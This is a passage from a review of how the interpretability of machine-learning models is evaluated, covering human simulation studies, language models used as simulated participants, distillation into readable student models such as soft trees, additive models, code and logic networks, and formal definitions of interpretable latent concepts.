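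Participants scored about 63 per cent on the reviews and 71 per cent on the census records before they saw any explanation, perhaps because they had learned something from the examples or made some of the same mistakes as the networks. Raw scores would therefore have made the explanations look much better than the gains do. Participants saw the material twice, and no group repeated the task without explanations, so practice could have added to the gains, though several were close to zero or negative.

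One of the failures shows why predicting a change is hard. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The testers changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were right. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive prediction, so its rule didn't apply to the new sentence, which no longer contained that word. LIME listed all three altered words but gave them weights too small to suggest that the prediction would flip.

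The altered sentence is also one that no reviewer would write. Hase and Bansal accept this, but argue that a model will still respond to such inputs, so it is worth knowing how. In their forward test, some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, so a low score may partly reflect poor memory. The test set was also deliberately unusual, because the model was wrong on half of it. This suits a comparison of explanations, but the scores don't estimate how often people would predict these networks correctly in ordinary use.

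### Do people know when an explanation has helped them?

Participants in the same experiment also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average ratings on both datasets, 4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for census records. The composite explanations came second on both, with 4.5 and 5.1, but their measured gain on the census records was only 0.3 points. Prototype explanations had the lowest average rating on the census records but the largest gain in counterfactual tests overall.

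Hase and Bansal checked more directly whether participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the altered case correctly. On the reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 went with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of success. On the census records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They found no evidence that ratings predict success, though they note that this doesn't prove there is no relationship. Even at the top of these ranges, the relationship would be modest. Experimenters who want to know whether people can predict a model therefore have to ask them to predict it, rather than rely on how satisfied they are with the explanations.

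### Can an automatic score stand in for people?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, but one problem with using proxy measures instead is that they disagree with each other. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) collected many models that all reached a required accuracy on the same data, then ranked them by four proxies: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features it uses, the average path length from the top of the tree to a prediction, and the average number of different features on that path. For models too complex to read directly, they applied the proxies to small trees fitted around individual cases.

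All four proxies are reasonable measures of simplicity, but the best model by one could rank far down by another. Every model in the collection had passed the accuracy threshold, so accuracy couldn't show which one people would find easiest to use. The researchers then simulated the choice between a good measure and one that is easier to obtain by treating one proxy as if it were the truth. Measuring the right quantity on a few cases could identify a better model than measuring a different one precisely, which supports running even small studies with people.

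Lage and colleagues then showed machine-learning researchers a tree and a list of feature values, and asked them to give the tree's prediction. An algorithm used their response times to choose which tree to try next, over ten rounds. Response times fell on both datasets, by more than practice could explain. The search moved towards trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, and towards trees with the fewest features on census data.

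So people may need different kinds of simplicity for different data, though Lage and colleagues describe these results only as trends. Response time is also a narrow measure. The participants had the tree in front of them and could have worked out any answer with enough patience, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had to rely on memory. Someone who can trace a tree quickly may not be able to describe it afterwards or notice its mistakes. The paper also cites earlier research in medicine in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

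### Counting concept detectors

In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) concluded that distillation makes a student model more interpretable as well as more accurate. Their students were ordinary image networks, not trees or rule lists, and they measured interpretability mainly by counting the "concept detectors" in a network's last convolutional layer.

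To find the detectors, they ran the network on pictures in which people had marked every pixel belonging to a concept, such as a dog or a striped texture. For each unit in the layer, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent of its values. They then divided the area these regions shared with a concept's marked pixels by the total area the two covered. If this ratio was above 0.05, they counted the unit as a detector of that concept. Two regions of equal size need to share only about a tenth of their area to pass this threshold, but Han and colleagues report that the result held when they varied the thresholds.

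A network trained on labels alone had 275 detectors and was 69.9 per cent accurate, while a distilled network of the same kind had 312 and was 70.8 per cent accurate. Label smoothing, which spreads a little of each label's probability evenly over all the classes, also raised accuracy, to 70.1 per cent, but cut the number of detectors to 219. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's probabilities, which reflect similarities between classes such as breeds of dog and so should help a student learn features that dogs have in common.

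The distilled network gained only 9 object detectors, far fewer than that explanation would lead one to expect. It gained 33 scene detectors and lost some for parts and materials, for a net gain of 37. Han and colleagues suggest that the distilled network's units cover the whole object and some of the background. In another version, where the teacher had the same architecture as the student, the number of object detectors did rise substantially, from 146 to 173.

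These results are decent evidence that distillation changes what a network's units respond to, but they don't show that anyone understands the distilled network better. Han and colleagues chose the detector count because it is intuitive and efficient. For it to serve as a proxy on Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, someone would first have to show that people do better with networks that have more detectors, for instance at predicting their outputs. A person could know what all 312 detectors respond to and still not know how the network combines them into a decision. The paper's other measures also involve no participants. They include whether heat maps highlight the distinguishing part of a synthetic picture, and whether positive words count towards a positive review.

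### Language models as participants

Another substitute keeps the simulation test but replaces the people with a language model. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *ConSim* to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers, including some that predicted a person's occupation from a short biography. Each method of extracting concepts found directions in a classifier's latent space and treated them as concepts. The simplest description of a concept listed the five words that activated it most strongly.

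The test has three phases. In the initial phase, the simulator (the language model in the participant's role) receives a description of the task and may also receive the concepts that matter most for each class. In the learning phase, it receives examples with the network's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each one. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the network's outputs on new texts without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the network was wrong on half the selected texts.

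The main advantage is scale. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, the researchers ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation by adding non-negative parts, ranked best overall. Explanations based on singular value decomposition ranked below no explanation, even though this method did well on several automatic measures. Two versions of Gemini 1.5, also used as simulators, produced similar rankings.

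But when the simulator could see the real names of the classes, explanations made no detectable difference. A language model can already recognize a surgeon's biography, and Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they ran versions that replaced the class names with labels such as "class 0" for "surgeon". Explanations then clearly improved the scores.

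In September 2026, a partly overlapping team repeated the work with newer simulators and some new datasets, and broadly reproduced the original ranking (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). They also tested a condition in which the simulator was given only a task description and the class names, with no examples, explanations or information about the network's behaviour. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

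Because the network was wrong on half the texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to agree with the network on at least 40 per cent of its errors, because the texts the network got right can contribute at most 0.5 and the other 0.2 has to come from those it got wrong. A likely reason for this agreement is that some texts are hard for any reader, especially in the tests that used easily confused classes such as physician and surgeon. Balancing the test cases therefore isn't enough, and experimenters still need to subtract the score simulators get without explanations.

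When the researchers did subtract it, three of the four simulators showed small gains from explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse. They propose that simulators mostly solve the task from prior knowledge and that explanations change few of their answers. Several observations fit this. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 0.712 despite giving different concepts for dentists. One gave words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth", while the other gave "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against a text being about a dentist. Gains were clearest on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

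Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The researchers added a baseline whose only "concepts" were the class names, and it beat every real explanation method. For a network that sorts biographies, this baseline tells the simulator that class 0 means "surgeon". It doesn't describe how the network recognises a surgeon, but it lets the simulator go back to classifying the texts itself.

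That casts doubt on the clear gains in *ConSim*, since they appeared only when the class names were hidden. A method may rank highly because its explanations contain words that reveal those names, such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Poché and colleagues note that removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words can also reveal them.

They recommend that future tests include plenty of the network's errors and a baseline that leaks the class names, which a real method would have to beat. Researchers should use several simulators, preferably capable ones, report the results for each, and repeat the tests enough to get stable estimates. Researchers should also report the size of the gains and whether they are statistically significant. The tasks should be new, or too hard for a simulator to solve from prior knowledge.

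Poché and colleagues note that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The small gains could also mean that these explanations contained little the simulators didn't already know. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of what they read. Even a better simulator would not show what people can do with an explanation. The original *ConSim* paper acknowledges that people have not been proven to rank the methods in the same order, and it presents the automated test as an inexpensive approximation that could help justify studies with people but not replace them.

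## Are trees, additive models and code still readable when they match a network?

A decision tree with five tests is easy to read, but a student model can rarely stay that small and still match a network. It may need more parts, more complicated parts, or a separate model for every case.

### Soft decision trees

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time. This works badly for images, because a single pixel carries little information about what a picture shows. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore let every test weigh all the pixels at once. At each test the tree computes

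p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of pixel values, w a list of learned weights (a "filter"), b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probability of taking the right-hand branch, which is why they call the tree soft. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible classes. To classify an image, the tree multiplies the branch probabilities along every path and uses the leaf with the highest product.

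"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" fixes the tree's depth first, then trains all the filters and leaves together on targets that combine the true labels with a network's predictions. On handwritten digits, the network was 99.21 per cent accurate. A soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45 per cent when trained on the labels alone and 96.76 per cent when trained on the combined targets. Distillation closed about half the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network.

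A full tree of depth 8 has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 tests and 256 leaves. Each test has one weight for each of the image's 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the eight tests on one path use 8 × 784 = 6,272 weights, and the whole tree uses 199,920. A path of the same length through an ordinary tree uses eight features and eight thresholds.

A filter can be shown as a picture, so nobody has to read its weights as numbers. Frosst and Hinton display a tree of depth 4 and point to a filter near the bottom that separates 3s from 8s by looking for ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. They write that one can fully understand a classification by simply examining the filters on the path. That is believable for this filter, but the displayed tree has 15 filters and the tree with the reported accuracy has 255. They did not test whether people could read either tree.

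A reader who takes the more likely branch at every test may also end up at the wrong leaf. Suppose the first test gives 0.6 for right and 0.4 for left, the next test on the right splits evenly, and the next test on the left splits 0.9 to 0.1. Both leaves on the right then have a probability of 0.3, but one leaf on the left has a probability of 0.36, so the tree uses that one. To be sure of the path, a reader may therefore have to evaluate filters that are not on it. Frosst and Hinton added a setting that makes the tests less soft, which should make such cases rarer.

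*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) removes the problem by converting the trained soft tree into one with yes-or-no tests and then pruning it. Each test still combines several features. If those include hidden features computed by other network layers, the reader needs separate techniques to find out what they mean.

On digits, the tree had become very hard to read as a whole and still did not match its teacher's accuracy. Making it deeper would not necessarily close the gap. Frosst and Hinton found that soft trees typically start to overfit with fewer parameters than networks do, because the lower tests receive only a small fraction of the training data.

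### Additive models and interactions

An additive model grows in a different way. Tan and colleagues write the general form as

F(x) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The first sum has one curve for each feature. The second adds a surface for each pair of features whose effects depend on each other, and later sums cover larger groups. These extra terms can make the student more accurate, but Tan and colleagues note that they also make it harder to interpret. A single curve no longer shows a feature's full effect, and some of the shapes have three or more dimensions. To see how age affects a prediction, a reader would have to combine the age curve with every surface that involves age.

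The number of possible terms rises quickly as terms combine more features. A credit dataset with 24 features has 24 curves, 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Engineers can include only a few pairs, and earlier research found that a limited number often recovers much of the lost accuracy.

Tan and colleagues mostly used curves alone, so the student keeps only the part of each interaction that separate curves can express. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the student's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) was 0.98 against the true values and 0.92 against the teacher's predictions, so it was almost as far from its teacher as from the truth. If the student's departures from the teacher were unrelated to the teacher's errors, the teacher's error would have been only about √(0.98² − 0.92²) = 0.34. One likely reason for the gap between student and teacher is that the morning rush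 matters on working days but not at weekends, which separate curves for hour and day cannot express.

### Short programs

Even a single curve can be hard to read, because accurate additive models often build their curves from many small decision trees, which makes the plots jagged. *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (Ravina, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) argues that people ignore some of this detail in a plot, and that two people may understand the same curve quite differently. The paper therefore replaces each curve with a few straight segments and prints the result as code.

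For each feature, the method runs the original function on the training data to get input-output pairs, then fits the segments that minimise the squared error. Five or six control points, where the segments meet or end, are usually enough. The teacher is already an additive model, so this shows how to simplify a model that people can partly read. An opaque network would first have to be distilled into an additive model, which could reduce accuracy.

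One of Ravina and colleagues' programs predicts re-arrest from ProPublica's records of defendants in Florida. It adds 3.13 to a person's score at age 18 and 0.59 at age 21, and subtracts 0.72 from age 46 onwards. It subtracts 0.45 for one prior offence and adds 2.15 for 38. Being 18 instead of 21 therefore raises the score by 2.54, almost as much as having 38 prior offences instead of one (2.59). Anyone who can read two lines of the program can see this and object to it. Ravina and colleagues point out that an organisation could also edit the code, for instance to limit how much prior offences count, and could set a maximum number of segments before training.

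Ravina and colleagues also distilled a model for ranking search results, with nearly identical accuracy. That dataset has 136 features, so with six control points per feature and two numbers per point, the program would contain 1,632 numbers. Each line would be as clear as the line about age, but a reader would have far more lines to keep track of. They support their claim that the programs are readable by comparing them with ordinary source code, which engineers review all the time, not by measuring how well people understand the programs.

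### Logic networks

In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) use students that resemble electronic circuits. The first layer turns each measurement into yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an enzyme level exceeds 40. Later layers combine conditions two at a time with operators such as AND and OR. The last layer counts how many of the resulting conditions are true for each class, and the student predicts the class with the highest count.

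Gradient descent cannot adjust a strict AND, so during training each unit holds a weighted mixture of possible operators and connections. After training, the unit keeps only the operator and the connections with the largest weights. Suh and Jha kept this procedure and added the teacher's probabilities to the training targets.

They tried four versions of the method on 20 tabular datasets. Even with the best version for each dataset, the student matched or beat its teacher on four, and came within one percentage point on four more. The table below shows the four datasets where it matched or beat the teacher, and three others. Accuracy is averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Operations are the steps the student needs to classify one case.

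| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 99.0% | 100.0% | 73 |
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 86.6% | 210 |
| Eye movements | 56.7% | 58.7% | 540 |
| Mushrooms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 874 |
| Hepatitis C | 98.1% | 93.6% | 22 |
| Diabetes | 94.9% | 85.8% | 9 |
| Letters | 97.0% | 75.5% | 252 |

All these students are much smaller than their teachers, which used between about 12,000 and 151,000 operations. But the two that a person could most easily trace, with 9 and 22 operations, were 9 and 4.5 points less accurate than their teachers. More accuracy did not always require a bigger circuit, since another student for diabetes was slightly more accurate than the undistilled version (86.1 per cent against 84.3) with half as many operations.

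Suh and Jha use the hepatitis student with 22 operations to show how a doctor could trace a diagnosis. It uses only four of the 12 available measurements. For one patient, the count was 8 for "disease" and 7 for "healthy". They explain the diagnosis by listing the conditions that contributed to the disease count: the enzyme ALP was above 40.62 units per litre, and the enzymes AST and GGT were below about 55 and 36.

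This explanation leaves out the seven points on the other side, although one more would have produced a tie. A doctor might also wonder why low AST and GGT should count towards a liver disease, since liver damage usually raises both. That question could reveal a fault in the student or a real pattern in the data, and someone can ask it because the circuit is readable. Suh and Jha report no test of whether doctors or anyone else could follow the circuit.

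### A new linear model for every case

Another approach keeps each model simple but fits a new one whenever someone wants a prediction. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, use a linear student, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. To predict a new case x*, their method gives each training case xⱼ a weight proportional to

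exp(−(φ(xⱼ) − φ(x*))² / s²)

where φ is the teacher's prediction and s² is the variance of its predictions. Training cases count most if the teacher gives them a similar prediction to the new case, even if they differ from it in other ways. The method adds the teacher's prediction for the new case as an extra data point, then fits the linear model with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. If the teacher is no better overall than a single linear model, the method uses the single model for every case.

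Craig and colleagues report that the local models nearly matched their teacher's accuracy across 17 benchmark datasets. On a dataset of cars and their fuel economy, the teacher had a mean squared error of 5.25, the local models 5.59 and a single linear model 10.81. The local model for one car used seven of the eight features and predicted 23.7 miles per gallon, against a true value of 23.9, and a person could check that prediction with a calculator.

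But each of the 157 test cars had its own model, so Craig and colleagues sorted the models into three groups to make them easier to grasp. The number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement helped among the most efficient. The single linear model had ignored both features.

Individual models can be large too. In a study of breast tumours from 536 patients, researchers predicted the activity of one gene from 17,322 others, and the median local model used 94 genes. When they refitted the models many times with a little random noise, typically only about 15 genes stayed in over 90 per cent of the refits. Those 15 give biologists a more reliable list to investigate, but the prediction still came from all 94.

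The local models are also less suited to working out what would happen if an input changed. Suppose a reader uses the formula for one car to work out the effect of removing 200 kilograms. For the lighter car, the teacher would make a different prediction, and the method would reweight the training cases and fit a different formula. The reader's answer may be close for a small change, but the old formula doesn't determine the new prediction. Someone could therefore reproduce every prediction and still do badly on counterfactual simulation.

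Craig and colleagues argue that the models are interpretable because they are linear and have few coefficients, and because a proof shows that the chance of selecting a feature changes little when one training value changes slightly. These reasons all concern the models themselves, not what readers can do with them.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Controlled experiments on readers have used much smaller models. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested rule sets of two to ten lines. They wrote the rules by hand to imitate those a machine might learn. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

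Participants could see the rules throughout. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or worked out whether changing one input would change the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over any answer. They say that many of the others were rushing to get paid, but the results cover only people who could already do the task.

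The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time for a correct answer, as estimated by regression.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in the output of each line | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

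A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, either under a name defined at the top or written out each time. The two results about concepts were statistically significant in both settings. The effects of length were significant in only one setting, and the effect of repetition was not significant in either.

A new concept therefore slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. People were also faster when the concept was written out in full, although naming it made each line shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that named concepts may make the rules harder to scan. That is a problem for any attempt to shorten a large student by naming its recurring parts. However, the names were new to the participants, and the paper cites an earlier study in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

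None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down without causing many more mistakes. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer on average to answer questions about a changed input than to make straightforward predictions, and they got more of those questions wrong. The experiment does not show how large a model can become before readers start to fail. A tree of depth 8, written out with one rule for each leaf, would have 256 lines.

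Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether smaller models are easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews two studies that found smaller models easier to interpret and one, by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which people judged larger models to be more understandable. It suggests that the studies measured different things. A larger model is harder to work through, but it may fit better with what people already know about the subject.

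Lage and colleagues also describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with a model that predicted house prices. People simulated the model less accurately when the explanation was longer or when they could not see inside the model, even after many examples. This result is better evidence than response times that small, visible models help readers, at least with forward simulation. Helping people decide when to trust a model is a separate matter. Lage and colleagues cite research on decision support for doctors in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance and reduced trust.

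### Can people follow a model that outperforms them?

A readable student may seem unable to do a task better than the people who read it, because anyone who can work through every step of a model can reach every answer it reaches. By this reasoning, a chess program that someone could run in their head would play no better than they could.

The argument is sound if "human ability" includes what people can do once they have the model. But a readable model can still be more accurate than people who don't have it, because training can find a simple rule that everyone has overlooked, and applying a rule is often much easier than discovering it. Anyone given Craven and Shavlik's five-test tree could forecast the exchange rate as well as the tree did, but few people would have come up with those tests themselves.

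If people are allowed paper and unlimited time, the argument weakens further, but simulatability also becomes nearly meaningless, because a patient person could work through any network. At five seconds per multiplication, the 6,272 weights on one path of the soft tree would take almost nine hours, or less if the person skipped the blank pixels. They would get the right digit at the end, but might not notice that one of the filters distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

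In a more demanding test, someone would study a model for a few hours and then apply it to new cases from memory, with a pen and blank paper. Many people could pass with a three-rule model for predicting re-arrest, but hardly anyone could with 255 filters or an ordinary tree of 255 tests, because they would have to remember every test and its place in the tree. To pass with a large model, a person would have to find some general idea that summarises it.

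People can also understand a system one part at a time, without running all of it in their heads, as programmers do when they read a long program function by function. Additive models suit this approach because a given age contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. The parts of a tree are less independent. The filter that separates 3s from 8s makes sense only for the images that earlier tests send to it. In a logic network, the same condition may feed into several later ones. An additive model with 100 parts may therefore be easier to understand than a tree or circuit of the same size, though none of the experiments above compared them.

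Human limits restrict how much detail a readable model can contain. If doing a task well requires thousands of unrelated details, no student model will be both accurate and easy to understand.

### Is there a simple model that is just as accurate?

Rudin gives a reason to expect that many tasks do not need so much detail. A dataset often allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. That model could replace a network but would not necessarily explain how the network works.

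Some results on tabular data fit this argument well. Tan and colleagues compared five methods of building a global explanation that could also make predictions. On credit applications, the five had AUC scores between 79.3 and 79.5 out of 100, and on pneumonia records they scored between 81.9 and 82.3. On the Magic dataset, scores ranged from 81.0 to 90.8, so the choice of method mattered much more there.

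A simple model may exist and still be hard to find. Ravina and colleagues got more accurate models by training a complicated additive model and then simplifying it to straight-line curves than by training such curves directly on the data. In Suh and Jha's results on liver disease, training on the labels alone produced a logic network with 58 operations and 59.4 per cent accuracy. The best distilled network had 66 operations and reached 74.9 per cent, compared with the teacher's 79.3 per cent.

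On other tasks, more than one kind of readable student has fallen well short of its teacher. Frosst and Hinton tried their soft trees on a table of simple numerical measurements of capital letters. The distilled tree was 81.0 per cent accurate, against 95.9 per cent for its teacher, a group of networks. On what appears to be the same dataset, Suh and Jha's best logic network was 21.5 points behind its teacher. Another readable model might do better, but putting data in a table is evidently not enough to let a simple student match a network. It may matter more whether the individual columns mean something useful for the task, as the number of prior offences does, unlike a crude measurement of a letter's shape.

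## When is a latent space explained?

The numbers in a network's latent space have no preassigned meanings. For example, nobody chose what each of the bird classifier's 512 coordinates should measure. To explain the space, researchers have to find something in it that they can name. They commonly do this in four ways, and a name such as "red beak" means something different in each.

### Four ways to name part of a latent space

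The simplest way to explain a latent space is to label one unit at a time. Researchers run the network on many images, collect the ones that activate the unit most strongly, and name what those images have in common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates the naming with CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. The tool averages the positions of a unit's top images and picks the closest label from a prepared list, or no label if none is close enough. A label such as "red beak" therefore describes only the unit's strongest examples, and moderate activation might mean something else. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, or to the same thing as other units.

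Another way is to start from a concept, such as red beaks. A researcher collects photographs with and without them and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the activations they produce. The classifier's weights define a direction in the latent space, called a concept activation vector. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain enough information to pick out red beaks, but the network may not use that information. Another method, TCAV, therefore checks whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class. Dreyer and colleagues point out that these methods examine only the concepts the researcher thought to test.

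Engineers can also train the model so that its dimensions vary independently, which researchers call disentanglement. They hope that one dimension will follow beak colour and another the bird's angle. Someone who then names a dimension "beak colour" is making a stronger claim, that it changes with beak colour and nothing else.

Finally, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary:

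s = ReLU(W·a + b),  â = s·D

Here a is the list of activations, s the strengths of the features, and â the reconstruction. W, b and D are learned, and each row of D is one feature's direction in the latent space. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers usually name a feature from its strongest examples, so the name means no more than a unit's label does. They hope each feature has a single meaning, but Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, note that features often still mix several. The training objective also doesn't measure whether a feature matters for the task.

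### Matching a person's own concepts

A name for a latent variable helps only if the reader would apply it to the same things the variable represents. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) conclude in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a representation is interpretable only relative to a particular person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A person's concepts also don't have to match the physical causes of what they see. Most people judge an apple by its redness and know little about the biology of ripening.

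Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the person a set of knobs, one for each of their concepts, and a display of the model's internal variables. In the simplest case, turning a knob changes one property of the input and leaves the others alone. If the person can see which variable goes with which knob, they can give the variable that knob's name. The representation is "aligned" with the person's concepts if two conditions hold for every named variable:

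- It responds to only one knob. While that knob stays still, turning the others has no effect.
- As the person turns that knob steadily in one direction, the variable moves steadily in one direction too, at least on average.

In symbols, each named variable Mⱼ must satisfy

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where G_π(j) is the one property that belongs to Mⱼ, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is a function that always rises or always falls on average as the property increases. The definition is causal because it concerns what happens when someone changes a property, not which properties occur together. If every red-beaked bird in a dataset also had webbed feet, the data alone could not show which of the two a variable followed. Changing one without the other could.

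Suppose the inputs are pictures of a square whose size s and brightness b each range from 1 to 5. The table shows three variables that someone might name "size".

| Variable | Responds only to size? | Moves one way as size grows? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s + 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| s + b | No | Yes | No |
| (s − 3)² | Yes | No | No |

If s is the size of a square, the variable (s − 3)² equals 4 for both the smallest square (s = 1) and the largest (s = 5), so a person who reads "size: 4" can't tell which one the model received. The variable is still perfectly disentangled, because it depends only on size. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition, so training dimensions to vary independently is not enough to justify naming them.

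The definition also covers properties that affect each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the temperature should change the variables for both temperature and colour, but changing the colour directly should leave the temperature variable unchanged. A group of variables can also represent a group of concepts, for instance when a model stores an object's position as an angle and a distance, as long as the person can follow the conversion. Which conversions people can follow depends on their knowledge and mental limits, so this part of the formal definition relies on testing people, and the paper suggests user studies for this.

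### Reasoning in a person's own terms

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by what a person can work out from the names. A model is interpretable to someone if that person, reasoning in their own terms, always reaches the model's answer. The paper calls this inference equivariance:

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x

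Here m is the model, h is the person's reasoning, and τ translates the model's variables into the person's words. In the paper's small example, a model classifies three objects:

| Object | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let X₁ mean "is a one", X₂ "is red" and the output "is even". For the red 0, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The person reads the translated input, "not a one, red", and also concludes that the number is even. The model and the person agree on the other two objects as well, so the model meets the criterion on these inputs.

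Now suppose a bad translation turns X₁ into "is a one" whatever its value. The person then believes every object is a one, answers "odd" each time, and disagrees with the model about both zeros.

A person can also reach the right answers when a model's variables have the wrong names. Suppose a model decides whether two lights have the same colour, and its variables labelled "red" are on for green lights and off for red ones. If both lights are green, someone who reads "red, red" correctly concludes, as the model does, that the lights match. Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar case in which the labels for zero and one are swapped, an example of what researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marconato's knobs would expose the error, because changing a light from green to red would switch "red" off.

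Inference equivariance amounts to a perfect score at forward simulation on every possible input. Barbiero and colleagues call a model partly interpretable if it meets this condition on only some inputs. Checking every input is impossible even for images of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) of them. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking combinations of concepts instead. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, but this works only if the concepts capture everything in the input that affects the output and each concept's name applies to the right things. Both conditions are usually in doubt for a distilled student.

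Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is in principle interpretable under their definition, since someone might find a suitable translation and line of reasoning. Experiments are needed to show whether actual readers can do so.

### Topics that fit better but make less sense

Topic models allowed researchers to test people on a latent space well before most of the work on concepts in neural networks. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. A newspaper article might be 70 per cent about film and 30 per cent about business. Researchers usually judged these models by the probability they assigned to words in unseen documents, much as they judge a classifier by its accuracy.

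Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, compared that measure of fit with human judgement. They trained three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They then gave online workers two tests, with eight people answering each question.

The first was the odd-one-out test, in which participants saw a topic's five most probable words and an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. The score was the share of people who found the intruder, and someone guessing would find it one time in six. In the topic intrusion test, participants read a document's title and first few sentences and saw four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the topics the model had matched most strongly to the document, and participants had to find the fourth, to which the model had given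 a low probability.

The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally fitted unseen documents best, but people did worst on its topics. In most cases, participants found word intruders most easily with a simpler model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Adding topics improved the fit of all three models but tended to make word intruders harder to find. One topic's top five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had assigned it to the topic.

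The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than it may sound. Each trend line rests on three points, one for each number of topics. The correlated model also fit only slightly better. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each unseen word about 4 per cent more probability than LDA did. It gave unseen words the highest probability in only three of the six comparisons, though it did better on a second measure of fit. Chang and colleagues also suggest that its links between topics may have made the test harder, because an intruder from a closely related topic might not look out of place. The other two models' scores on the topic intrusion test hardly changed as topics were added. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that the best-fitting model has the clearest topics.

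*An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports that research from 2014 found a strong correlation between word-intrusion scores and people's direct ratings of topics on a three-point scale. This correlation supports the word test and makes it less likely that the original result came from a quirk of the task, but it does not repeat the comparison with fit.

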